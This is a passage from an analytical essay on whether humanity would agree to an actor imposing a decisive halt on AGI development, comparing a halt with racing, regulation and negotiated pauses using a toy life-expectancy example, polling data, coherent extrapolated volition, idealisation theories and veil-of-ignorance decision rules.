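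Another alternative to a halt is slower development under rules, which is roughly what Amodei wants. Critics often object that China would overtake any country that slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies so closely. Limits on American computing power or research methods would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. Holding back finished models for longer might not reduce the lead, because Chinese companies would also wait longer for models to learn from. If these estimates are right, the US could impose rules without waiting for China to agree.

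The last is a negotiated pause. In a version Bostrom describes, the US and China suspend large training runs for a limited time and perhaps let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centers are idle.

The example of Ruth, Omar and Lin shows how much the choice of alternative matters. Suppose AGI arrives after *d* years and, as before, either kills everyone, now with probability *q*, or gives each of the three another nine years. A person who would otherwise live *L* years, and who is still alive when AGI arrives, expects *d* + (1 − *q*) × (*L* − *d* + 9) years. The delays and risks in the table are invented, except for the race's 20 per cent risk, which is the top of Hinton's range.

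| Outcome | Ruth | Omar | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent halt | 8 years | 40 years | 70 years |
| Race: AGI now, 20 per cent risk | 13.6 | 39.2 | 63.2 |
| Rules: AGI in 3 years, 10 per cent risk | 15.6 | 44.4 | 71.4 |
| Negotiated pause: AGI in 5 years, 4 per cent risk | 16.5 | 47.2 | 76.0 |

The permanent halt beats the race by two votes to one, because Omar and Lin prefer it, but loses to the negotiated pause by three votes to none. A permanent halt removes the danger from AGI but also all its benefits. The pause removes most of the danger and only delays the benefits. The race offers the benefits at once, but at a risk Omar and Lin find too high.

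The length of the halt can change this result. Suppose the actor halts AGI for ten years instead, and the risk is again 4 per cent when work resumes. Omar would expect 47.4 years and Lin 76.2, slightly more than under the negotiated pause, because they get more safe years before taking the risk. Ruth would die before the halt ended. The vote would go two to one for the halt, although the three people's preferences have not changed.

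So far the table has included the negotiated pause as if people could choose it directly, but talks can fail. Suppose the talks either produce the pause or collapse into the race, and the actor loses the chance to halt AGI while they go on. Lin would prefer an immediate permanent halt if the chance of collapse were above about 47 per cent, and Omar would if it were above about 90 per cent. Ruth would always prefer to try the talks. The majority would therefore choose the talks unless the chance of collapse were above about 90 per cent.

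How likely talks are to fail depends on what each side wants. The New Indian Express describes a model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two countries race for AI. The model has four outcomes: both countries race, both pause, the leader pauses while the other sprints to catch up, or both would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat. Inspections could help in the last case. The actor's case is strongest if both countries are set on racing, since a decisive halt would prevent little if both would pause anyway.

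Cheating on a negotiated pause may be hard to detect. The newspaper's columnist notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban covered only the kinds of test that other countries could detect from a distance, and that a data center training a new model looks from outside like one answering questions. This makes a negotiated pause less reliable, but it also counts against the halt, because the actor has to find the same data centers.

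Comparing the halt only with a race also leaves out the actor's other options. An actor strong enough to stop every developer in the world could probably do something less drastic, such as impose a short stop and use it to get governments to negotiate. If antibiotics would also have saved a patient, a doctor can't justify amputating by saying that she would have died without treatment. The comparison with a race shows that people would prefer the halt to doing nothing, but to show that they would choose it, the actor has to compare it with the alternatives too.

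### How a halt could do harm

In the toy example, stopping AGI has no side effects. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying AGI's benefits. The list is separate from his argument that even a high risk from AI can be worth taking for the extra years of life. It gives no probabilities, so it can't show by itself that a halt is a bad idea.

Several of the harms come from campaigning. If calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows, the public may ignore later warnings. A campaign could also make governments more aware of AI's strategic value and so intensify the race. It could radicalise some supporters and lead AI companies to close ranks and sideline safety researchers. An actor who halts AGI without warning avoids most of these harms before the halt, though people might become radical afterwards when they learn about it.

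Others come from pauses with gaps. Work might continue in secret or move to less cooperative states. Countries that signed an agreement could cheat, or accuse one another of cheating and end up in conflict. An exemption for national security would push AI into the military, and badly designed rules could create paperwork without making anyone safer. A decisive halt by definition stops AGI development everywhere, so it has no such gaps if it works. But the people whose agreement the actor claims should know how likely it is to work, and a specification in which success is certain leaves out one of the main reasons to refuse.

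The remaining harms apply to a decisive halt at least as strongly as to an ordinary pause.

- The halt comes too early, people decide that it was pointless, and they resist a later one that is necessary.
- It causes a recession, and people who expect less from the future fight harder over what there is.
- The world remains exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI and to other threats that better AI could have reduced.
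- The enforcers build a system of control that pushes the world toward totalitarian rule.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving during the halt, so AI advances in a sudden and more dangerous jump when it ends.
- A temporary halt becomes permanent, even if nobody ever decides that it should.

Bostrom explains how that last harm could happen even if everyone involved is reasonable. Suppose the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, like Omar, and want AGI to arrive in a few decades, when it is safer. By then others have replaced them, and these successors have their own reasons to wait a few more decades. Competition would normally break this pattern, so Bostrom worries more about a single dominant actor, which a decisive halt creates.

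He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause by using up its own lead on extra precautions, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A decisive halt has no such natural end. The actor could commit in advance to ending it on a set date or under set conditions, but people would have to believe the commitment.

### What polls show

Surveys may show what people would accept. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a forum post about the October 2025 Statement, reports that the organisers' polling found 64 per cent agreement with the Statement and 5 per cent support for the status quo. The matching 64 per cent in the AP-NORC survey is a coincidence, since that figure concerned AI's speed and not a prohibition.

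The polling on the Statement measures support for a prohibition that would end under certain conditions, not for a permanent halt. If both figures come from the same question, nearly a third of respondents fell into neither group. They may have wanted regulation without a prohibition or had no opinion. The figures also don't show how many of the 64 per cent would still choose a prohibition over slower development under rules.

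A pollster might ask half of a sample, "Should governments ban superintelligence, or let companies race to build it?" and the other half, "Should governments ban superintelligence, or let companies build it slowly under strict rules?" The difference between the two results would show how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. Another pair of questions could describe the same ban with and without an end date.

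Ruth, Omar and Lin have in effect already answered such a pair. A pollster who asked them only to choose between the permanent halt and the race would report a two-thirds majority for halting AGI. If an opponent asked them only to choose between the halt and the negotiated pause, he could report unanimous opposition among them.

Petitions are weaker evidence than polls because people choose whether to sign. The Future of Life Institute counts 71,390 signatures on the Statement, about nine for every million people in the world. According to figures that Mowshowitz quotes, *Pacing the Frontier* was signed by 9.8 per cent of employees at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Those who didn't sign may have objected, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter.

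A poll that finds a majority for prohibition refutes the claim that hardly anyone would accept limits on AI, and it gives the actor some evidence about what people fear. If the poll is well designed, a sample of two thousand is large enough to represent that country. But only 64 per cent of respondents agreed, so if the rule is unanimity, the claim that humanity would agree to a halt fails.

Even the majority can disappear when someone specifies the terms of the ban. Suppose 64 out of 100 people support "a ban on superintelligence". Half of them want a ban that ends when scientists agree on safety, and would reject a permanent one. The other half want a permanent ban, and would reject a temporary one as a trick to restart development. Each version then has 32 supporters, so a majority would vote against either.

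Respondents may also have a particular enforcer in mind. Most people who support a ban probably imagine governments passing a law that a later government could repeal. They could support the ban in every poll and still refuse to let one company, or one group of people, impose it on the world.

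## Choosing who agrees and how far to idealise them

Even when the terms of the halt and the alternative are fixed, whether humanity would agree depends on who counts as humanity. In the toy example, Omar and Lin outvote Ruth in favour of a permanent halt when the alternative is a race with a 20 per cent risk. But Lin is a child, and if only adults vote, Omar and Ruth are tied.

### Who counts as humanity

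Living adults are the easiest group to include because most of them could form an opinion if asked. Children have more years to lose in a catastrophe, but a small child has no view about AGI. Her parents could answer for her, though their answer would be a judgment about what is good for her rather than her own view. Another option is to predict what she will think as an adult, but she would probably come to favor whichever world she grew up in, with AGI or without it.

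*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky notes that a six-month-old has no aim of becoming an adult. That aim comes from genes and parents, so a procedure that developed only the infant's own wishes might never produce an adult. Adults therefore have to supply part of the answer to what the infant would want.

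Including people who are not yet born changes the question. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, note that people who care a great deal about their own survival may need superintelligence to arrive soon enough to save them. A delay harms those who die waiting, but not people born after it, who would never exist if AGI had already killed their would-be ancestors.

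Suppose the choice is between the five-year negotiated pause, after which the risk is 4 per cent, and a 75-year halt, after which it is 3 per cent. Ruth, Omar and Lin would all die before the long halt ended, so for them it is no better than a permanent one, and all three choose the pause. Now add people who will be born in 80 years and will live 80 years without AGI or 89 with it. Their life expectancy is 86.3 years with the long halt and 85.4 with the pause, so they choose the long halt. Four such people would outvote the three who are alive. Even they would refuse a permanent halt, because it would give them only 80 years.

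This calculation gives zero years to a person who never exists, which is disputable because nobody would be there to miss those years. A halt would also change who is born, because people would meet different partners and have children at different times, so "future people" isn't a fixed list of parties. Yudkowsky counted only people alive at the time, whose wishes include hopes for their descendants. That makes the group definite, but future people then matter only as much as the living care about them.

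States might agree on behalf of their citizens, which would reduce eight billion parties to about two hundred. The result could differ a good deal from what the citizens want. For example, if 51 per cent of people in two countries favor a halt and everybody in a third country of the same size opposes it, the states favor the halt by two to one, although only 34 per cent of the people do. Governments also have interests of their own, and many of them don't answer to voters. And because an actor can ask two hundred governments whether they agree, it has much less excuse for imagining their agreement than for imagining that of eight billion people.

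Yudkowsky suggests a way to choose the group without rigging it. He imagines terrorists who are building a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake, and asks what advice he would give them. Neither side could persuade the other to consult only people like themselves, so each would tell the other to include everyone. An actor who wants to halt AGI could likewise ask whom an opponent with the same power should consult. This test rules out counting only one's own country or only people who already fear AGI. It doesn't settle whether to count the unborn, because people on either side of the dispute could accept either rule.

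### Five ways to improve the parties

After choosing the group, someone has to decide how much to change its members before asking them. Idealisation can go through five steps, each taking the members further from who they are now.

1. Correct factual errors. A woman might oppose a halt because she thinks it would switch off ChatGPT, when its terms leave existing systems running. Correcting her removes an objection to something nobody proposed.
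2. Remove faulty reasoning. Someone might prefer a halt to a pause, a pause to a race, and a race to a halt. No choice could satisfy him until he gave up one of these preferences.
3. Add full information. This removes ignorance, including ignorance of what it would be like to live for another century or to lose a child to a disease that AGI could have cured.
4. Allow long reflection. This removes haste, along with desires that people would disown. A man who wants a halt mainly because he envies rich programmers might drop the idea once he noticed.
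5. Let people reason together. Ruth would have to hear why Lin is afraid, and Lin would have to hear what the halt costs Ruth. This removes the one-sidedness of thinking alone.

It isn't obvious why anyone should idealise the people whose agreement counts. A comment on Gwern's forum post *Against utilitarianism* quotes a comparison that Enoch made in 2005. People keep a charged battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a weak battery could make it show the wrong time. If the watch's reading determined the time, they would have no such reason to care about the battery. An actor who treats agreement as evidence of what is good for people therefore has a reason to correct people's errors first. An actor who thinks the agreement itself permits the halt needs a different reason, perhaps that the corrected answer is truer to people's deep commitments.

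### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal uses all five steps. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". The AI would model individual minds and their influence on one another, and would act only where the resulting wishes agreed.

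Yudkowsky names three quantities that can prevent a clear answer.

- Spread is unpredictability. A better-informed Omar might accept the halt in half of the ways his thinking could go and refuse it in the other half.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone might resent a halt if anyone imposed it and complain just as bitterly if nobody did.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance they would need long education and argument. At long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

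A simple majority doesn't settle the matter, because a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. This rule could favor a halt, which prevents AGI, or protect people from one, since a halt is itself a drastic act that many would want to prevent. The result depends on which course one treats as normal. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about the rule before he published, because requiring so much agreement could make it too hard to correct the programmers' first design.

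He accepts that humanity may turn out to want nothing coherent. The programmers may then try another plausible definition of "want", but he allows only about three attempts and thinks anyone who needs more has failed to understand the problem. The actor who halts AGI should accept a similar limit, because if humanity agrees only under the sixteenth definition, the actor has mostly found out which version of humanity would agree.

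Yudkowsky would let people extrapolate each other's wishes much less than his imagined AI could. He says a person helping a friend should extrapolate only as far as the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering. If the friend, Fred, says, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," the helper should accept that. Many AI developers have said much the same about halting, so by this rule a company or government that shut them down couldn't claim to be carrying out their wishes. Yudkowsky adds that a coherent extrapolated volition would have no moral authority and that he would feel no duty to change his mind to match it.

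He expects people's wishes to converge as they learn more, because many disagreements rest on different guesses about facts, and because hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Stuart Armstrong takes the opposite view in the forum post *CEV*: "The more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes." Armstrong would first find what people already share and only then extrapolate it. Learning more could end a quarrel over a halt if two people disagreed only because one had misunderstood its terms. It could also end an agreement if one person supported the halt only because she wrongly believed that AI has no medical uses.

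### Choosing between idealised selves

In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that idealisation gives a single answer even for one person. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would value it. A person's beliefs, habits and wishes are mixed together, rather than forming a clear list of goals that more knowledge would leave unchanged. Idealisation is supposed to turn this mixture into a set of values, so different procedures can produce different values.

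In one of his examples, a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Her idealised self is an egoist if full information includes reading the novel, but may still be an altruist if the novel counts as brainwashing. The order of experiences could matter too. Omar might accept a halt after reading first about extinction and then about ageing, but refuse it if he read about them in the opposite order.

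Carlsmith considers three ways to pick the right procedure, and finds trouble with each.

The first option is to find a procedure that is best whatever the person thinks. Facts alone can't settle a conflict between two things a person wants for their own sake, so full information, though promising, is not enough. People can judge a scientific method by whether it leads to the truth, but they can't check this procedure against a separate truth about a person's values, because the procedure is supposed to determine those values.

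The person could instead be idealised in whatever way she now endorses. But she may be torn about this as well. She could also endorse a bad procedure, such as one that shields her present beliefs from evidence.

Choosing an idealisation procedure by the preferences a person would have after idealisation is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. The person might also approve of a bad procedure after going through it, just as someone brainwashed into fanaticism would probably be grateful for the brainwashing.

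Carlsmith allows that the idealisation procedures might converge, or that they might disagree but still have something in common. For example, few idealised versions of anyone would want to spend their life eating bricks. He ends by treating idealised selves as advisers whom people may choose to heed, and denies that anyone is bound by what their idealised self would want. On this view, an actor who tells Omar that his idealised self accepts the halt is giving him advice that he may reject.

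### Objections to full information

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that the third step, adding full information, is an unworkable way to find out what is good for someone. A fully informed self has to compare the lives the person could lead. Some facts about a life may be known only by living it, so the informed self may have to live each of those lives.

As *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument, an idealised person could experience the lives she is comparing in two ways. If she lives them one after another and remembers each, her memories change the later lives. Someone who has spent two centuries with AGI's medicine can't then live an ordinary life of 80 years as a person who has known nothing else. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may judge the same life differently from inside different ones, and it isn't clear how to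 combine her verdicts.

In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) argued that the related ideal of a bird's-eye view over all one's possible lives makes no sense, because the temperament that lets someone appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating another. For example, a gambler and a cautious parent see the same risk differently, and nobody can fully take both views at once. Loeb (1995) concluded that philosophers should abandon the full-information approach.

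Defenders have answered that a good enough memory could hold several outlooks together, and that Sobel demands a perfection nobody expects of ordinary judgments. Gwern presses the second reply, arguing that most of the difficulties go away if the informed self may sometimes be wrong. This is a fair answer for someone choosing between careers, but it helps the actor less. Omar's choice in the toy example depends on a difference of 0.8 years in about 40, so a small error by the judge would reverse it.

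### Too little or too much

These objections leave the actor with a dilemma. If the specification changes people only slightly, they still disagree, but if it changes them a great deal, the agreement may no longer be theirs, or whoever wrote the specification may have built the agreement into it.

Ruth, Omar and Lin already know all the relevant facts of their small world, reason without mistakes and use the same probabilities. They still disagree, because Ruth would lose years under a halt, while Lin would gain years. Their disagreement doesn't come from an error, so correcting their beliefs or reasoning can't remove it.

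The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* know far more about AI than most people, yet they still disagree about whether anyone should halt AGI. This suggests that knowing a lot about AI isn't enough to produce agreement. It doesn't show that idealised people would disagree, because many of the signatories have money or careers at stake and none has full information.

Longer reflection could lead them to agree by changing what they care about. Compared with the race at 20 per cent risk, Ruth loses 5.6 years under a permanent halt, while Omar and Lin gain 7.6 years between them. If reflection led everyone to value a year of another person's life at four-fifths of a year of their own, Ruth would accept the halt and the vote would be unanimous. At two-thirds, she would refuse. Nothing about Ruth now shows which figure she would reach, so her answer depends on the figure someone else chooses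 for her.

A specification can go further and make Ruth completely impartial, or indifferent to her own death. At some point the person who agrees is no longer Ruth in any way that would matter to her. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind theories that measure a life by the person's own desires, which is that the goals used must not be completely alien to hers. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related point that the limits full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ruth, for example, cares about nine more years partly because she expects to have so few left.

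The best reply to the dilemma is that some steps of idealisation are uncontroversial and may be enough. Hardly anyone wants to be held to an opinion that rests on a misreading, or to two opinions that contradict each other. Murphy suggests that a more modest information requirement might escape the objections of Sobel and Rosati. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need years of education to help design one, and that education might turn him into any of several quite different people. But even without it, he doesn't want a machine that turns the solar system into paperclips.

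This reply works for some questions. All three people in the toy example prefer the negotiated pause to the race, by 2.9 to 12.8 years, so only a large change to their outlook would make any of them prefer the race. They disagree about the permanent halt, and the modest steps do not resolve that disagreement. Among real people, modest correction would probably show that almost nobody wants everyone to die and that very few want AGI regardless of the consequences, but a decisive halt needs agreement on much more than that.

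### Approximating agreement at limited cost

Usually nobody can work out what ideal bargainers would agree to, so Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems approximate the agreement, putting in more effort when accuracy matters more. In roughly increasing order of effort, a system could follow an existing rule, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, simulate a negotiation between the people affected, or get those people to negotiate in person.

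They suggest scoring an arrangement by its Nash product, which multiplies together each person's gain compared with what happens if nobody cooperates. The system picks the method with the highest expected product after subtracting the cost of using that method. A simulation is worth running if what it reveals about people's interests improves the result by more than the simulation costs.

With the race as the starting point, the negotiated pause gives Ruth 2.9 extra years, Omar 8.0 and Lin 12.8, and the product of these gains is about 300. Slower development under rules gives them 2.0, 5.2 and 8.2, with a product of about 85. The permanent halt is excluded because Ruth would lose 5.6 years, and on this account a contract has to leave each party better off than staying out of it, even if a majority accepts the halt over the race. Bargaining could make the halt acceptable to her only if Omar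 and Lin could compensate her, and they can't give her years of life.

Methods that take little effort do poorly on a question like this. Existing rules conflict, since people may stop someone who is endangering others but may not seize control of other people's work. Simulating a negotiation requires estimating what billions of people want, often by guessing. Levine and colleagues say that actual bargaining matters most in new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement, and a worldwide halt is such a situation. They mention citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of people deliberate and make a recommendation. An assembly would carry out the modest steps of idealisation with real people, who could say afterwards whether they still recognised the resulting opinion as their own.

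## Letting the parties choose behind a veil of ignorance

Ruth, Omar and Lin know all the relevant facts and still disagree about a halt, because each also knows how many years they have left. Behind a veil of ignorance they would not know this, because people there choose between arrangements without knowing which person they will turn out to be. They therefore can't favour the old over the young, or AI developers over everyone else. As Stefánsson explains in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2019), the hope is that their preferences will match those of a fair-minded planner.

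If people behind the veil also agree on how good each life is and share one attitude to risk, they all reason alike, and one person's choice can stand for everyone's. The actor then no longer needs to choose between majority rule and unanimity, but must specify how a single person should choose under uncertainty. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for this, which lead to different conclusions about a halt.

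### What Rawls meant the veil for

Rawls introduced the term "veil of ignorance" in 1971, though the economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device in the 1950s to argue that a society should maximise average welfare. Rawls's parties choose principles of justice for the "basic structure" of society, which distributes rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, stresses Rawls's view that the right principle for regulating something depends on what kind of thing it is. A halt is a single act, so showing that people behind a veil would choose it doesn't show that Rawls's theory supports it.

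The actor could answer that AGI would change the basic structure by changing who has work, wealth and power. That is plausible, but then the parties would have to compare whole societies, including the liberties people have in each. Stefánsson's version of the veil covers only the distribution of welfare, not rights, and a calculation in years of life is narrower still. Someone might welcome the years that a halt gives her and still object to one actor deciding what everyone else may build.

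### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's party assumes she has an equal chance of being each person. She picks the option with the highest expected utility, which means she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If she measures value in years of life, she only has to compare averages. For Ruth, Omar and Lin, these are as follows.

| Option | Average expected years |
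|---|---|
| Permanent halt | 39.3 |
| Race: AGI now, 10 per cent risk | 43.5 |
| Race: AGI now, 20 per cent risk | 38.7 |
| Rules: AGI in 3 years, 10 per cent risk | 43.8 |
| Ten-year halt, then 4 per cent risk | 43.9 |
| Negotiated pause: AGI in 5 years, 4 per cent risk | 46.6 |

She prefers a permanent halt over the race if the risk is above about 19 per cent, so her answer still changes within Hinton's range of 10 to 20 per cent. The veil does reverse the choice between the ten-year halt and the negotiated pause. The ten-year halt won a vote by two to one, because Omar and Lin each gained 0.2 years from it, but behind the veil Ruth's loss of 8.5 years outweighs their gains.

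Weithman criticizes the assumption of equal chances. To use it when choosing principles for a society, the parties would have to know how many people each principle would put in each social class, and he thinks nobody could know this for some principles. In the choice about halting AGI, this difficulty arises only for the world with AGI. Statisticians can estimate how many people have about eight years left to live, but nobody can say how many would be rich, poor or powerless in a world with AGI.

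Rawls gave his parties no probabilities. They choose the principles under which the worst position is best, a rule known as maximin. Philosophers still dispute whether maximin follows from the lack of probabilities. Gustafsson (2018) argues in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* that even parties without probabilities would not choose Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst off. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019) reply in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* that he assumes individual rationality carries over to collective choices, which begs the question in favour of utilitarianism. Munoz-Dardé complains in *Equality & Justification* that people often present Rawls's reasoning as a requirement of rational choice theory. If she is right that this misrepresents him, an actor can't defend maximin simply by calling it the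 rational rule.

### Between the average and the worst case

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) defends a rule between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. In Buchak's example, someone with a dull, stable job worth 4 units of utility considers joining a start-up. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of giving him 1 unit, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7. He should move if he maximises expected utility, since the start-up's is 4.01, but he should stay if he follows maximin, since its worst result is only 1.

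Buchak calculates the value of the start-up by starting with its worst result and adding the possible gains. The worker is sure of at least 1 unit. He has an 80 per cent chance of at least 3 more, a 30 per cent chance of another 2, and a 1 per cent chance of 1 more still. Multiplying each amount by its probability and adding the results gives 4.01 again, but a cautious person may give an uncertain gain less weight than its probability. If the worker squares the probabilities, the value is 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, and he keeps his job.

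She thinks a wide range of such weightings is reasonable, but that people behind the veil should use the most cautious one in the range. She argues that when someone chooses between two treatments for a stranger whose attitude to risk they don't know, it seems right to pick the safer one if the two are otherwise about equally good. People behind the veil are also choosing for others whose attitudes they don't know. If they square probabilities as the worker did, they prefer the permanent halt to the race when the risk is above about 14 per cent, rather than about 19 per cent.

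Nebel argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) that Buchak's use of the veil leads to choices that every rational individual affected would oppose. A halt could be one such choice. Suppose AGI brings a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that immediately kills everyone, and otherwise adds a fifth to everyone's remaining years. Three people who care only about their expected years each expect 8 per cent more life without the halt, so all three refuse it. A party behind the veil who squares the probability of the better outcome values life without the halt at 3 per cent less than life with it, and so accepts the halt on their behalf. Buchak would defer to the three if she knew their attitudes to risk, but nobody behind the veil knows those attitudes.

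Stefánsson considers parties who are also averse to ambiguity, meaning that they prefer known probabilities to unknown ones. For example, many people would pay more to bet on heads with a coin they know is fair than with a coin that has either two heads or two tails, when they have no idea which, even if they think heads is equally likely with both coins. Stefánsson argues that this preference is a reasonable form of risk aversion, and that parties behind the veil who have it would choose a form of egalitarianism over both Harsanyi's principle and Buchak's.

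Parties who dislike unknown probabilities have a reason to prefer the halt, because death rates are well known and the risk from AGI is not. A crude way to model this dislike is to have the parties judge each option by the worst probability they take seriously. With Hinton's range, they would use 20 per cent and accept the permanent halt over the race, whereas Harsanyi's party would use the midpoint of 15 per cent and refuse it. But a halt could also go wrong in ways nobody can attach a probability to, including the harms Bostrom lists, so a dislike of unknown probabilities doesn't always favour it. Stefánsson himself allows that readers may conclude from such results that the veil is too sensitive to subtle modelling choices to settle disputes about distribution.

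### How much risk a longer life is worth

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom asks what would maximise the life expectancy of people now alive. He doesn't use a veil, but Harsanyi's party would ask the same question if she knew she was one of those people and cared only about years of life.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average if nobody ever builds superintelligence. If someone builds it and it goes well, medicine reduces everyone's chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the chance that it kills everyone is *p*, launching it gives (1 − *p*) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 as long as *p* is below 97 per cent. In general, launching beats a permanent halt if the risk is below

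1 − (years left without AGI ÷ years left with it).

This risk threshold depends heavily on how much AGI would extend people's lives. If AGI added only 20 years to the average person's life, giving 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

| | Ruth (8 years left) | Omar (40) | Lin (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI adds 20 years | 71 per cent | 33 per cent | 22 per cent |
| AGI gives everyone 1,400 years | 99 per cent | 97 per cent | 95 per cent |

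If AGI adds 20 years, the three would disagree about a permanent halt at any risk between 22 and 71 per cent. If it gives them 1,400 years, their ages hardly matter, and they would all refuse a permanent halt even if the risk were several times Hinton's highest figure. An actor who wants their agreement must therefore dispute either the 1,400 years or the idea that people should simply maximise expected years.

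Bostrom accepts that most people don't maximise expected years. Few would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, though someone maximising expected years would be indifferent. He models this by raising the value of a life to a power below one, so each extra year adds less than the one before. Studies of how people value the length of their own lives typically find powers between 0.65 and 0.85, and he uses 0.74.

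The next table applies each rule to the choice between a guaranteed 40 years of life and AGI. The thresholds for expected years come from Bostrom's simplest model, which he applies to both 1,400 and 60 years. The other rows are new calculations that use total years of life, without the discounting and quality-of-life adjustments in his fuller models.

| Rule | Threshold if AGI gives 1,400 years | Threshold if AGI gives 60 years |
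|---|---|---|
| Expected years | 97 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Years to the power 0.74 | 93 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Expected years, with squared probabilities | 83 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Years to the power 0.1 | 30 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Maximin | Refuses any risk | Refuses any risk |

With 1,400 years at stake, ordinary caution barely changes the answer. The threshold falls to 30 per cent only with a power of 0.1, which is a very unusual attitude to risk. Someone with a power of 0.74 would give up a certain 40 years of life for a coin flip between death and about 102 years, whereas someone with a power of 0.1 would need the prize to be more than 40,000 years.

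The parties' choice also depends on what AGI offers. The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises it, the answer depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the planner tolerates much more risk if the AI also reduces mortality. People who are already rich gain little from more money but still value extra years of life. An actor could therefore expect more agreement to a halt from people who think AGI will mostly make them richer than from people who think it will cure ageing.

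### Halting for five years

People lose less from a temporary halt than from a permanent one, but some die before it ends. The earlier examples left out most of this loss because Omar and Lin were certain to outlive a five-year pause. Bostrom assumes instead that a person faces the same chance of dying every year until AGI arrives. Someone like Omar, with 40 expected years left, then has about a 12 per cent chance of dying within five years.

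If AGI is ready now and carries a 20 per cent risk, launching it gives him 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years. If there is a five-year halt first, he can expect to live about 4.7 years of it and has an 88 per cent chance of surviving to the end. If the risk at that point is *q*, his total is about 4.7 + 0.88 × (1 − *q*) × 1,400 expected years. The halt gives him more expected years than launching now only if it reduces the risk from 20 per cent to below about 10 per cent.

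Lin needs the risk to fall only to about 14 per cent, because she is less likely to die while waiting. Ruth has a 46 per cent chance of dying during the halt, so she would refuse it even if it removed the risk completely. A party with an equal chance of being any of the three would also refuse. If AGI offers only 60 years instead of 1,400, Omar loses much less by waiting, and a fall in risk from 20 to about 18 per cent is enough for him.

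The assumption of a constant death rate makes waiting look worse than it is. It implies that one person in 40, or about 200 million people, would die each year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. The actual rate is lower because most people with decades left are unlikely to die soon. At that rate, about 4 per cent of people now alive would die during a five-year halt. An average party who expected AGI to give them 1,400 years of life would then accept the halt if it reduced the risk from 20 to about 17 per cent.

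Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research makes AGI steadily less dangerous. Let *m* be the yearly death rate now, *n* the death rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which the risk declines. People who want to maximise their expected years should launch AGI when the risk has fallen to

(*m* − *n*) ÷ (*m* + *r*).

With his death rates, and a risk that falls by a tenth every year, the parties should wait until the risk is down to about 19 per cent. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50 per cent. With the actual death rate, they should wait until the risk is down to about 6 per cent.

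The rule gives some support to a halt but very little to a permanent one. In Bostrom's models, a long wait is best only if the risk starts very high and falls at a moderate rate. A long wait is unnecessary if the risk falls quickly, and achieves little if it hardly falls at all. People should refuse AGI for good only if it is almost certain to kill everyone and safety research makes almost no progress.

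### Who is worst off

The maximin result was clear in the table of thresholds because everyone in it was guaranteed 40 years under a halt. When people have different lifespans, the result depends on how the parties identify the worst case.

The parties could compare the expected years of whoever is worst off. That is Ruth, who expects 8 years with a permanent halt and 13.6 in the race at 20 per cent risk, so they would choose the race. If they instead compared the worst possible outcomes, they would choose the halt, because everyone might die at once in the race, whereas even Ruth gets 8 years under the halt.

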